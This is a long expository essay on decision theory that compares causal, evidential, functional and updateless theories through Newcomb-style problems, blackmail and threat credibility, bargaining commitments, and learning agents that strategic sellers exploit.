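People who make this case grant that any decision theory can do badly if a mind reader pays a million dollars to followers of a rival theory, or punishes people for what they would do in some other problem. They compare theories only on problems they consider fair, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. In a fair problem, a predictor may respond to what an agent chooses but not to its reasons for choosing. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because anyone who predictably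 takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasons.

To illustrate an unfair problem, Yudkowsky and Soares invent a rule of picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could reward people who follow this rule and punish everyone else, but that wouldn't make it a good rule.

The condition excludes very few exploitative offers. The seller of boxes, the researcher and Conitzer's bookmaker all respond to choices, and would treat everyone who made the same choice alike. The condition does exclude a fine for following a particular theory, but a fine isn't an offer, since no one can refuse it.

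The case is also hard to state precisely. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who keeps a copy of a functional decision theorist and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The original always loses, although the punishment depends only on her act. They would rather compare her result with a causal theorist's result in a game built around a copy of him. But they admit they have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another. Skalse's boxes raise the same difficulty.

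In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz objects that the word "depends" hides the original dispute. Causal theorists will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control. Evidential theorists can read "depends" in terms of evidence, and on that reading their own rule will often do best. Schwarz sees no neutral reading on which functional decision theory always does best.

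He also describes a man who is deciding whether to have children, knowing they would make him miserable. The man has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So he follows the theory, has children, and is more miserable than a causal theorist would be.

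### Being free to walk away

Oesterheld and Conitzer distinguish getting less money from choosing to lose it. A causal theorist in Newcomb's problem usually gets less than a one-boxer, but he hasn't lost anything. In the Adversarial Offer, he pays with his own money when he could have kept it. They note that a problem can always reward people for using a rival rule, but that this gives no general way to make people lose money when they are free to walk away.

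Someone who refuses every offer never loses money to an exploiter, provided that refusing is free. So although someone can design a problem in which any given rule is outperformed, not every rule lets an exploiter take money from its followers. But a person who refuses every offer can't buy bread, so avoiding such losses can't be the only test of a rule.

The distinction also weakens Lewis's defence that there was no million for the two-boxer to take, because the buyer of a box could have kept his dollar by declining. He can point out that someone who declines usually has two full boxes in front of her and passes up a certain gain of $2, but she still ends up with more money than he usually does.

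A causal theorist might also say that his theory isn't meant for such cases and shouldn't be judged by them. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that their offer resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show the theory's advantages. They add that some of the most influential arguments for maximizing expected utility are Dutch books. It would be odd to accept those arguments and then ignore a Dutch book against one version of expected utility maximization.

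By this standard, Newcomb's problem and Skalse's boxes don't count against a rule, because nobody has to lose money in them. Ordinary threats don't count either, since a victim who refuses to pay suffers the damage. The blackmail letter does count. The researcher doesn't cause the scandal, so an agent that refuses is no worse off than if he had never written.

### Equal opportunities

Wells thinks riches do reveal rationality when everyone has had the same opportunities, and uses this standard to argue against evidential decision theory. In Wells's example, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent must take the box but can either pay $3,000 for it or take it for free, so paying is plainly a mistake.

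Wells then adds a light and a predictor. The light is on if the box holds the check and the predictor expected the agent to take it for free. It is off if the box holds the invoice and she expected the agent to pay. Otherwise she tosses a coin to set the light. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and the light is on. For an evidential theorist, paying for the box is a sign that it holds the check, which would leave her with $3,000. Taking it for free leaves a one-third chance of the invoice, so it is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free −$4,000. She would therefore pay whether the light was on or off. Foreseeing this, she spends $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causal theorist looks, takes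 the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

An evidential theorist could do as well as a causal theorist if she could bind herself to look and then take the box for free. Wells replies that the causal theorist can't bind herself either. But Wells also counts a plan as an option only if the agent is certain she would carry it out if she tried. By that definition, looking and then taking the box for free is an option for the causal theorist but not for the evidential one, so it is doubtful that they have the same opportunities.

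Arif Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells hasn't described a decision problem in which the claim against evidential theorists is true. He identifies four decision problems that the example could describe and argues that evidential theorists do at least as well as causal theorists in each, though they usually have better opportunities. He also offers another case in which causal theorists have equal opportunities and end up poorer.

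The figures support Ahmed on choices made after seeing the light. Whether the light is on or off, those who pay for the box do better than those who take it for free. They do worse overall because the light is off for them three-quarters of the time, compared with a quarter of the time for the others. Similarly, in the blackmail case, those who pay the blackmailer look better off only if one starts counting after the letter arrives.

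Ahmed also disputes the claim that two-boxers never had a chance at the million. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (Ahmed, 2019) starts with an example from the free will debate. A man called Black has put a chip in Jones's brain to detect a pattern that must appear before Jones can decide to vote for McCain. If it appears, Black will make him vote for Obama. The pattern never appears, and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. Philosophers who use such examples typically say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain, even though Black did nothing.

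Suppose Jones now has two buttons. Button O pays $1,000 and button M pays nothing. But if the chip detects the pattern that must come before a decision to press M, Black adds a million dollars to the payment for either button. Pressing O is like taking both boxes. By the reasoning about the vote, Jones has no opportunity to press M without getting the million. Since Black does nothing to stop him pressing M, he has an opportunity to get the million. A two-boxer can avoid this conclusion by denying that Black took away Jones's chance to vote for McCain, so the argument affects only people who accept that Black did.

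The three standards give different verdicts on the same problems. In the table, "yes" means that doing badly can count against a rule.

| | Outcome depends on choices, not reasons | Agent can avoid any loss by refusing | Equal opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Yes | No | No |
| Skalse's boxes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adversarial Offer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blackmail letter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
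| Conitzer's bets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threat made only to people who would pay | Yes | No | No |
| Fine for following a theory | No | No | No |

The "yes" for the letter under refusal leaves out the scandal, which the agent can't prevent. Opportunities are equal because every agent can avoid any loss if there is no scandal, and every agent loses $150 million if there is one.

The Adversarial Offer fails Wells's standard because the seller fills the boxes differently for people she expects to decline. But that difference doesn't excuse the buyer's loss, because the people who declined made no use of their better boxes. They did better by keeping a dollar that he could have kept too.

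Bad luck is a more convincing excuse for the victim of a threat, who can't refuse without losing something and would not have been threatened if the blackmailer had expected him to refuse. Schwarz thinks that someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should pay, because he can no longer choose to avoid the threat.

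## The case for refusing so that the offer is never made

Advocates of choosing by policy disagree with Schwarz about the $1. They think the victim should ask which policy for answering such demands would serve him best overall, counting the demands it would deter as a benefit. By this reasoning, it can be right for him to refuse a blackmailer even when refusing does him great harm, and right to keep an expensive promise to someone who has already done her part.

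### What a threat has to earn

In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, but pressing it costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

Suppose first that Alice has to spend the $500 just to make the threat, as a blackmailer might have to pay for compromising photographs. If Bob pays with probability *p*, the threat brings her *p* × $1,000 on average, so it is worth making only if *p* is above one half. In general, a threat that costs *c* to make and brings *d* if the victim pays is worth making only if the chance of payment exceeds *c*/*d*. So a threatener who knows that her victim always refuses will not make the threat.

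In the example, Alice spends the money only if Bob refuses and she presses the button. If she would really press it, she gains $1,000 with probability *p* and loses $500 otherwise, so the threat is worth making only if *p* exceeds one third. If she is bluffing and the bluff is free, any chance of payment is enough. A reputation for refusing may therefore not deter bluffers, but a bluff doesn't harm someone who ignores it.

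Bob can also make the threat more expensive for Alice to carry out. Suppose he has a button of his own that destroys $2,000 of her money and costs him $1,000, and she is certain he would press it if she pressed hers. Pressing hers would then cost her a total of $2,500, so the threat is worth making only if the chance that he pays is above 71%. This works only if she believes he would spend $1,000 on revenge.

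Paying may cost Bob more than $1,000, because other people may hear of it and threaten him too. A causal decision theorist who expects this has an ordinary reason to refuse. The decision theories disagree about cases where paying won't lead to more threats.

### Making a threat believable

Once the victim has refused, carrying out the threat usually leaves the threatener worse off than backing down. The economist Daniel Ellsberg discussed this problem in a 1959 lecture, later printed as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). In his game, the victim complies or resists, and the threatener then accepts the result or punishes him. Ellsberg described four ways for the threatener to make punishment plausible. She can bind herself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that she would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for her to do, or appear to be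 irrational.

Alice doesn't have to convince Bob completely. He loses $1,000 if he pays, and $10,000 if he refuses and she presses the button, so on a simple calculation he pays if he thinks the chance of her pressing it is above 10%. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960), a paper on nuclear strategy from the same series of lectures, calls this kind of threshold a "critical risk". In that paper, it is the probability of an American attack at which the Soviet Union would find striking first as attractive as waiting.

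A Tim Harford column, reprinted by InvestSMART as *The art of blackmail* (2013), describes a bank robbery in which an old woman put a glass of colourless liquid on the counter and handed the teller a note saying it was acid. She had nothing to gain by throwing it, but the teller gave her a bagful of money. When the police arrested her at a later robbery, the glass held tap water. Harford points out that tellers had little to lose by complying, since the money wasn't theirs. He adds that banks began to install locks and alarms that staff couldn't override. A robber then has less to gain from frightening a teller.

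An agent can still benefit from appearing irrational. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025), which models bargaining between a victim and an attacker who has locked the victim's files, notes that an attacker who rejects every counteroffer may seem more credible and get a larger ransom. But the attacker gains nothing by demanding more than the victim can afford.

Victims can use Ellsberg's methods too. Someone who publicly announces that she never pays stakes her reputation on refusing, so a blackmailer who hears her has less reason to try. Under functional decision theory and updateless decision theory, an agent can refuse for the same reasons without having announced or promised anything.

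### Refusing without a promise

*Functional Decision Theory* illustrates this with a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that notifies the victim by letter, then publishes the information unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so to avoid exposing herself, she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose for now that her predictions are perfect.

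Causal and evidential decision theorists both pay the blackmailer, because the program is already running and they would lose $1,000 by paying but $1,000,000 by refusing. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she can safely blackmail them.

A functional decision theorist treats her choice as the output of a procedure that the blackmailer has also worked through in making her forecast. With the letter in her hand, she reasons as follows:

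1. If my procedure's answer to such a letter is "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and runs the program, and I lose $1,000.
2. If its answer is "refuse", the blackmailer foresees that instead and never runs the program, so I lose nothing.
3. Refusing has the better result, so I refuse.

If the blackmailer's predictions are perfect, she never sends a letter to someone who reasons this way, even though the reasoning looks like a refusal to face facts when the letter has already come.

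The case is harder when the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Someone who always pays loses $1,000. Someone who always refuses receives a letter 0.09% of the time and then loses $1,000,000, for an average loss of $900. *Functional Decision Theory* therefore recommends that a victim refuse even when she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. The two policies are equally good at an error rate of 0.1%, which is the demand divided by the damage. Above that rate, the theory recommends paying.

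Updateless decision theory reaches the same answer by ranking whole policies. The agent considers how each policy would do on average, given what it believed before any letter arrived, and follows the best one whatever it then observes. Here "pay if a letter comes" loses $1,000 on average and "refuse if a letter comes" loses $900, so the agent refuses. The theory is called updateless because the agent doesn't revise this ranking after seeing the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of their theory that chooses policies rather than single actions, though they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

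A causal decision theorist might also decide to refuse, but through different reasoning. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) studies whether such an agent could arrive at the policy that is best to choose in advance by changing its self-locating beliefs (its beliefs about where in the problem it is). For instance, an agent that seems to be holding the letter might suspect that it is a simulation the blackmailer is running to make her forecast. If so, refusing would prevent her from sending the letter.

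### The driver in the desert

The same reasoning rules out a general distrust of targeted offers. In a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and being left there would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. A driver will take him to the city if he agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying.

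Causal and evidential decision theorists wouldn't pay, because in the city they are already safe and paying would only cost them $1,000. If they can foresee this, they can't honestly say they will pay, and the driver usually leaves them in the desert. A functional decision theorist reasons that if his decision procedure's answer in the city were "don't pay", the driver would probably have left him there. So he pays, and she usually gives him a lift.

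The offer is targeted, since the driver would turn away an otherwise identical hitchhiker who would not pay. It is also worth nearly a million dollars. The table gives the average loss in both cases, using the blackmailer who makes mistakes.

| Policy | Blackmail | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Accept the lift but don't pay | Not applicable | $990,000 |
| Refuse every targeted offer | $900 | $1,000,000 |

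Someone who pays the driver in the desert still loses $10,990 on average, mostly because the driver misreads one honest person in a hundred, but someone who refuses every targeted offer never gets into the car. An agent that chooses by policy considers what each policy leads other people to do, so it refuses the blackmailer and pays the driver instead of following a general rule for or against such offers.

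Telling a threat from an offer is easy here, though it can be hard elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that intuitions about such cases depend on how people describe the cases. Paying the driver has the same structure as taking only the box with the million in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Many people who would pay the driver would take both boxes, perhaps because cheating a rescuer seems worse than outwitting a predictor.

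An agent that can't reason in this way could make a binding promise to the driver. But whatever makes promises credible can make threats credible too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns of this in discussing proposals to let artificial agents make commitments that others can trust. It adds that such commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which would give people a reason to hand more decisions to the agents.

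### After the letter has come

Schwarz calls it "insane" to advise a blackmail victim to accept ruin rather than pay $1, because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He assumes that the victim is certain never to be in a similar situation again, and that the blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting the victim's response.

The $1 demand makes the advice to refuse sound worse than it is. If ruin would cost the victim $1,000,000, functional decision theory recommends refusing only if the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer less than once in a million cases. If the blackmailer is very accurate but errs more often than that, the theory also recommends paying. The disagreement remains, though, because the theory does recommend that the earlier victim lose $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

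Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by appealing to commitments. Before any letter came, a causal or evidential decision theorist would have paid for a way to bind herself to refuse. They argue that if binding herself would have been rational, it is also rational to act predictably as though she had. This resembles McClennen's case for resolute choice, except that the coffee drinker's plan protected her from her own later choices, while the blackmail victim's policy affects what the blackmailer does, provided the blackmailer can foresee it.

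Most game theorists treat the power to commit as something an agent either has or lacks. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) models a defender who sends costly signals to a possible challenger. The challenger never attacks a defender who is certain to fight. A defender who can commit in advance to a rule for sending signals does better on average than one who can't, because without that commitment a defender with less at stake would be tempted to depart from the rule. Functional decision theorists claim to get the benefit of commitment just by reasoning correctly, but they benefit only if the other side can tell that they reason this way.

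Schwarz accepts that he can't refute the policy view from premises that both sides share. He thinks whether its followers do better depends on whom one compares and over what period. Among people who have received a demand, those who pay do far better, but over a lifetime those who refuse may do better because they receive fewer demands. Schwarz thinks it makes sense to consider the lifetime results, and compares this to asking which rule an engineer should build into an agent, but he adds that the answer depends on the environment.

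Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulates direct competition between agents using functional decision theory and followers of other theories, and argues that the theory's advantages are robust. Sjölander makes the engineer's comparison differently, with a measure that imposes each theory on a whole population. Sjölander shows that, under certain assumptions, the optimal theory by this measure is a rival to functional decision theory called personal decision theory, which tells agents to maximize what they believe their own utility would be if they acted differently.

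Schwarz would also build the agent with different preferences but keep the causal rule. A causal decision theorist with a strong sense of pride might prefer ruin to giving in, and a blackmailer who knew this would leave him alone. Gratitude could similarly make the hitchhiker in the desert want to pay.

Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, model anger that depends on what people had expected, and find that it can commit someone to carrying out a threat. They tested the model in an experiment where some participants could send messages and people were asked what they believed, and the results supported it. But anger can make a blackmailer's threats credible, just as it can a victim's refusal. Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed functional decision theory.

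His more technical objection is that the theory requires agents to suppose something impossible. If a procedure answers the letter with "refuse", supposing that it answers "pay" is like supposing that a correct sum had a different result. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, so the supposition doesn't settle what the blackmailer would have done. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the theory's main drawback.

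But Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who refuses", which may be false but isn't impossible. The calculation about mechanical blackmail can use this supposition instead, because it needs only how likely each kind of agent is to receive a letter.

### Threateners who do not respond

Refusing helps only if it affects whether the threat is made. Suppose Alice decides whether to commit to pressing the button and Bob decides how he will respond, and neither knows what the other has chosen.

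| | Bob will pay | Bob will refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Alice will press unless he pays | Alice gains $1,000, Bob loses $1,000 | Alice loses $500, Bob loses $10,000 |
| Alice makes no threat | No change | No change |

If Alice's decision doesn't depend on Bob's policy, a policy of refusing gains him nothing and costs him $9,000 more than paying would whenever she makes the threat. Refusing is the better policy only if it makes the threat less than a tenth as likely, because the damage is ten times the demand. If the damage were twice the demand, halving the chance of a threat would be enough to break even. Functional decision theorists can accept this, because their theory doesn't recommend refusing a threatener who takes no account of the victim's choice.

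Some threats depend on the victim's category instead of how the victim decides. A fraudster might threaten everyone over seventy because people of that age have often paid. Yudkowsky and Soares use a case called the smoking lesion to separate predictions from mere correlations. In this case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. The lesion doesn't depend on anyone's decision procedure, so a functional decision theorist who enjoys smoking smokes.

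Neal considers a version of the smoking lesion problem in which the lesion affects which decision rule people use, and thinks functional decision theory should still recommend smoking. He challenges critics of causal decision theory to say where they start to disagree with it as cases move from lesions towards Newcomb's problem. Similarly, if a blackmailer relies on old records of how other people behaved, an advocate of refusing has to explain why the victim's choice makes a difference.

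Other threateners do care how the victim will respond, but commit themselves before he can influence them. Even if the two can predict each other perfectly by reading each other's source code, that doesn't determine which of them gives way. The threatener may foresee that the victim will refuse, and so not make the threat. But *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that it is just as plausible that she commits herself to punishing a refusal, and that the victim sees this and gives in.

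Being the worse predictor may even help. If Bob can read Alice's plans but she can't read his, she can commit to pressing the button, knowing that he will see her commitment, and he can't deter her with a policy that she can't see.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, without caring whether someone's past malice created the options they now face. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they think might give in without retaliating, and usually give in to credible threats themselves. When two of them meet, each therefore wants to commit first. But Kokotajlo warns that committing too soon can be disastrous, because both may bind themselves to incompatible demands before learning what they need to know.

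Updateless reasoning might restrain the threatener as well as the victim. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes an agent that doesn't yet know whether it will be in a position to make threats or to receive them. If it thinks other agents' decisions are closely tied to its own, it may adopt a policy of never making threats, and keep to that policy even after learning it could profit from a threat. But a threatener that sees no strong connection between its decisions and those of others has no such reason to hold back.

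### One refuser among many

Even a threatener who cares whether her targets give in may ignore one person's policy if she is threatening a large group. *Blackmail, continued* gives the example of American prosecutors, who are often said to pile on charges so that defendants will plead guilty to something less. For this to work, they must occasionally take a defendant who refuses to trial and seek a very harsh sentence. A defendant who announces that he never makes deals may only make it more likely that they choose him.

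Suppose a threatener demands $1,000 from each of 1,010 people and can't tell in advance who will refuse. A thousand pay, ten refuse, and punishing each refuser costs her $500. She takes in $1,000,000 and spends $5,000. If one more person refused, she would still make the threat. Her scheme stops being profitable only when at least two people refuse for every one who pays.

If everyone in the group followed updateless decision theory and knew it, they could all refuse, and the threatener would have no reason to threaten them. In a mixed group, the few who follow it may have to pay. *Blackmail, continued* concludes that even a perfect updateless agent must sometimes give in. That conclusion is an objection to always refusing, but not to choosing by policy, because in those cases paying is the best policy available.

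One reply is that refusers could identify themselves so that the threatener leaves them alone. A commenter on the post points out that the threatener must also be able to show everyone else that she can tell refusers from payers. Otherwise, payers who see refusers go unpunished may conclude that refusing is safe for them too, so the refusers' safety depends partly on what the payers understand.

Another reply is that the group could organize. If all defendants insisted on a trial, they might overload the courts, but each would be tempted to accept a good deal while the others held out. A group that would punish the threatener together could deter her more effectively, because she would risk retaliation from everyone for only one person's money.

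Sometimes a group even has an advantage. If the threatener would punish everyone for a single refusal, each member has less reason to pay, because he may lose his money and be punished anyway. He may also hope that the others will pay enough to satisfy her.

### What refusal assumes about the other side

DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a good decision theory, which tells agents to choose the best policy, doesn't by itself imply that they will refuse unfair demands. Many discussions of threats draw that conclusion, but it also needs assumptions about other people. An agent that commits to fair terms and rejects unfair ones needs the other side to do the same, or at least to choose its demands in response to that commitment.

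But the other side may reason the same way. The agent ignores an aggressive demand because yielding would invite exploitation. The other side can expect many agents to give in to a demand it refuses to change, and so ignore the agent's commitment to fairness. Two updateless agents who each ignore the other's demands are like drivers playing Chicken, each hoping the other will swerve. The more strongly each expected the other to swerve, the more reason it has to keep going, and their expectations may conflict.

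It might help if both agents reasoned so similarly that each could treat its own choice as settling the other's. DiGiovanni doubts that sharing a decision theory is enough. Two agents can accept the same theory and still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or start with different beliefs about whom they are likely to meet. Agents in a prisoner's dilemma can at least agree that they both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but in bargaining each may prefer a different agreement, and reasoning well doesn't tell them which one to choose.

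DiGiovanni also denies that causal decision theorists are at a general disadvantage, because they can commit in advance when other people will see the commitment and respond to it. A critic in the comments replies that if causal decision theorists have to commit to behaving like followers of the rival theory, they seem to be conceding that the rival theory is better. DiGiovanni answers that they need to do so only where the commitment affects what others expect. Someone who never had the chance to influence others can lose by acting as though they had.

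The critic is right that an agent may not have thought about making commitments by the time it meets a blackmailer who has already forecast its response accurately. An agent that refuses only if it has already committed to refusing will then pay, and a good forecaster will have expected that. But whether the blackmailer forecasts that well, and whether she acts on her forecast, are facts about her that can't be derived from any decision theory.

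A formal model suggests that repeated dealings can make fair demands easier to sustain. In Pei (2025), *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, two players divide a sum in every period and can commit to demands at a small cost. If their demands are incompatible, both get nothing that period. When they play only once, neither ever commits to anything less than the whole sum. When they play repeatedly and past agreements shape the starting point for the next division, patient players can reach an equilibrium in which they commit to fair demands in almost every period. Pei shows that such an equilibrium exists, but its existence doesn't guarantee that players who begin with incompatible demands will find it.

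## The case for learning from results, and sellers who exploit learners

An agent that deals with the same parties repeatedly can keep records. If a certain kind of offer keeps turning out worse than it looked, the agent can stop accepting it without finding out why anyone made it. The cause might be a faulty product, a predictor or bad luck, but all of these show up in the results. The agent also doesn't have to settle whether its choice is evidence about what is in a closed box.

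### Promises and tests

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) turns this view into an exact standard. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each one, the agent picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which is a rule that recommends an option in each decision and promises a certain reward for taking it.

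The agent has to meet two requirements. First, in the long run, its estimates may not be higher on average than the rewards it gets. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent can reject those promises only if it keeps testing the hypothesis by doing what it recommends, and the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit. If the hypothesis delivers what it promises, the agent must raise its estimate to match, and the first requirement then obliges it to earn that much.

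The promises prevent a mistake that comparing plain averages can cause. Suppose an agent can pick 0.2 or 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.6 or 0.9 in even rounds, and receives the number it picks. If it tests "take the larger number" only in odd rounds and "take the smaller number" only in even rounds, the first rule averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the worse rule looks better. But the first rule can come with a promise of 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds. It meets that promise in every test, so the agent can't keep rejecting it.

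The standard also covers offers too complicated to analyse. If someone offers the agent a bet on a digit of π so remote that nobody can calculate it, the only guidance from orthodox decision theory is to calculate the digit. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns over many such bets to treat the digits like tosses of a fair coin, provided that it can't predict them.

### A sure half against a predictor

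Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the standard with a simplified version of the Adversarial Offer. In each round the agent can take a sure 1/2 or a second option, which pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the sure 1/2 in that same decision and 0 otherwise. The second option would therefore pay more only when the agent doesn't take it.

Orthodox theory assumes an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, including what its own program will do. Here the assumption leads to a contradiction. If the agent knows it will take the sure 1/2, it knows the other option would pay 1, so it should take the other option instead. If it knows it will take the other option, it knows it will get nothing, so it should take the 1/2.

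The learning agent avoids the contradiction because it uses only rewards it has received. One hypothesis always recommends the sure option and predicts a reward of 1/2. This prediction is exactly right in every test, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 1/2, and its long-run average reward must be at least as high as its estimates. The second option gives no reward whenever the agent takes it, so the agent can average 1/2 only by taking the sure option in almost every round.

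By the same reasoning, the agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. In such cases it generally ends up choosing as an evidential decision theorist would, whereas a causal agent can keep losing to a predictor no matter how many times it has already lost.

### What the tests cost

One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the smaller of the reward it promises and its account balance. The agent follows the highest bidder, deducts the bid from that hypothesis's account and adds the reward it receives. A hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of money. Every account also receives a small allowance, so even a hypothesis with a terrible record is eventually tested again. The allowances shrink over time, but their sum for each hypothesis grows without limit.

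The agent loses little to the tests in the simplified offer. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of an allowance, hypothesis number *i* gets 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. Suppose the hypothesis that recommends the sure 1/2 comes first on the list. A rival must then bid at least 1/2 to win, and its account loses the whole bid if it recommends the second option. The rivals' combined allowances cover at most about 10 such tests in the first thousand rounds, 20 in the first million and 30 in the first billion. The tests never stop, but after a million rounds the agent has lost at most about 10 of a possible 500,000 units to them.

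Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose each decision includes an option with a guaranteed reward, and the agent can identify that option and its guaranteed reward with a modest amount of computation. Then, in the long run, the agent's average reward will be at least the average of the guaranteed rewards. An agent that can decline an offer can usually guarantee keeping what it has, so a bookmaker can't keep taking money from it at a steady rate, whether through Dutch books or closed boxes.

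The guarantee holds only in the limit, so it doesn't cover the agent's first hundred rounds, or even its first million, and it doesn't protect against a stranger who makes one offer and leaves. The agent also needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice and forecast a reward of 1 for a different one, and the agent would never test that forecast.

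The guarantee is also only a minimum. If Alice threatens Bob in every round, the best he can guarantee himself is to lose only the $1,000 he pays her, so an agent that learns to pay every time still meets the standard. Two agents that meet the standard can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but they can also settle on a very lopsided bargain, as long as each gets more than it could have guaranteed itself.

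Finally, the agent judges each decision by its immediate reward. If accepting an offer today leads to worse offers tomorrow, it doesn't count them against today's choice, so a patient seller can exploit the agent.

### Regret

Research on learning in games mostly uses a different standard, called regret. An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and the most it could have earned by repeating the same action every round, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed. A no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret per round approaches zero over many rounds.

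Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains why an agent that always takes the action with the highest total so far can earn nothing. An opponent who can foresee each choice can always put the reward on another action, although with two actions, one of them would have paid at least half the time. The same opponent can defeat any method that doesn't involve chance. A common solution is to choose at random but give actions with better records a higher probability. With *k* actions and *n* rounds, this keeps average regret below 2√(ln *k* / *n*) times the range of payoffs. For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 3% of the range.

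Oesterheld and colleagues don't require low regret, partly because that requirement can favor agents that earn less. In one of their examples, a predictor knows the probability *p* that the agent will take option 1. Option 1 pays 1/4 + *p*/2, and option 2 pays *p*/4 more than that. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4, because option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always takes option 2 has no regret but earns only 1/4. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, and a causal theorist would say that the second agent chose correctly but was offered lower payoffs.

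### A seller who starts by giving things away

Mechanism design is the study of rules of trade that work when participants act strategically. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) uses it to study how much a strategic seller can earn from a buyer who simply learns from experience. The question was practical because an earlier study had found that most bidders for advertisements on the search engine Bing behaved much like no-regret learners.

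In their introductory example, a seller has one item to sell in each of, say, 1,200 rounds. The item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half of the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in the remaining quarter, in random order. The seller knows these odds but doesn't know what the item is worth to him in any particular round. If she charged 25 cents in every round, he would always buy and she would earn $300. She would earn the same by always charging 50 cents, since he would buy half the time, or $1, since he would buy a quarter of the time.

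Instead, she lets him either pass or bid $1, and he learns the price only after bidding. The price is zero for the first 600 rounds and $1 for the last 600. He keeps a separate running total for each value of the item. He keeps bidding until the total from bidding falls to zero, which is what he would have earned by passing.

| Value of the item | Rounds 1–600, free | Rounds 601–800, price $1 | Rounds 801–1,200, price $1 | Total |
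|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | +$75 | −$75 | Passes | $0 |
| 50 cents | +$75 | −$25 | −$50 | $0 |
| $1 | +$150 | $0 | $0 | +$150 |
| Seller's income | $0 | $200 | $200 | $400 |

When the item is worth 25 cents, he gets it free 300 times and gains $75. After the price rises, he loses 75 cents on each purchase, so 100 purchases use up his gain. This value comes up every other round on average, so he keeps buying until about round 800. When the item is worth 50 cents, he loses more slowly and keeps buying until the end. The seller earns $400, a third more than any fixed price would bring her.

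Braverman and colleagues argue that only someone who knows the seller's plan would find it obvious that the buyer should stop paying $1 for something worth 50 cents. The buyer can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or temporary, and his method gives more weight to a long run of good results than to a short run of bad ones.

Oesterheld and colleagues' accounts would stop this particular scheme much sooner. While the item is free, a hypothesis that recommends bidding and promises the item's value earns exactly what it promises, so its account builds up no surplus to offset later losses. The seller profits because the buyer compares bidding with passing instead of with what he had come to expect.

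### Taking nearly everything

Braverman and colleagues call a learner mean-based if it almost never takes an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of the best action. Many standard no-regret methods are mean-based. With enough rounds, the seller can earn as close as she likes to the item's full average value from any mean-based buyer. In the example, she would earn nearly $600 instead of $400.

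To do this, she offers a range of bids. Each is generous at first and expensive later, and she staggers the changes so that when one bid goes bad, another still has a good record. She can fix the whole plan before the first round, and it works whatever the odds of the different values. Finding the best plan against a known learner can be computationally hard, according to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), but a seller doesn't need the best plan to do well.

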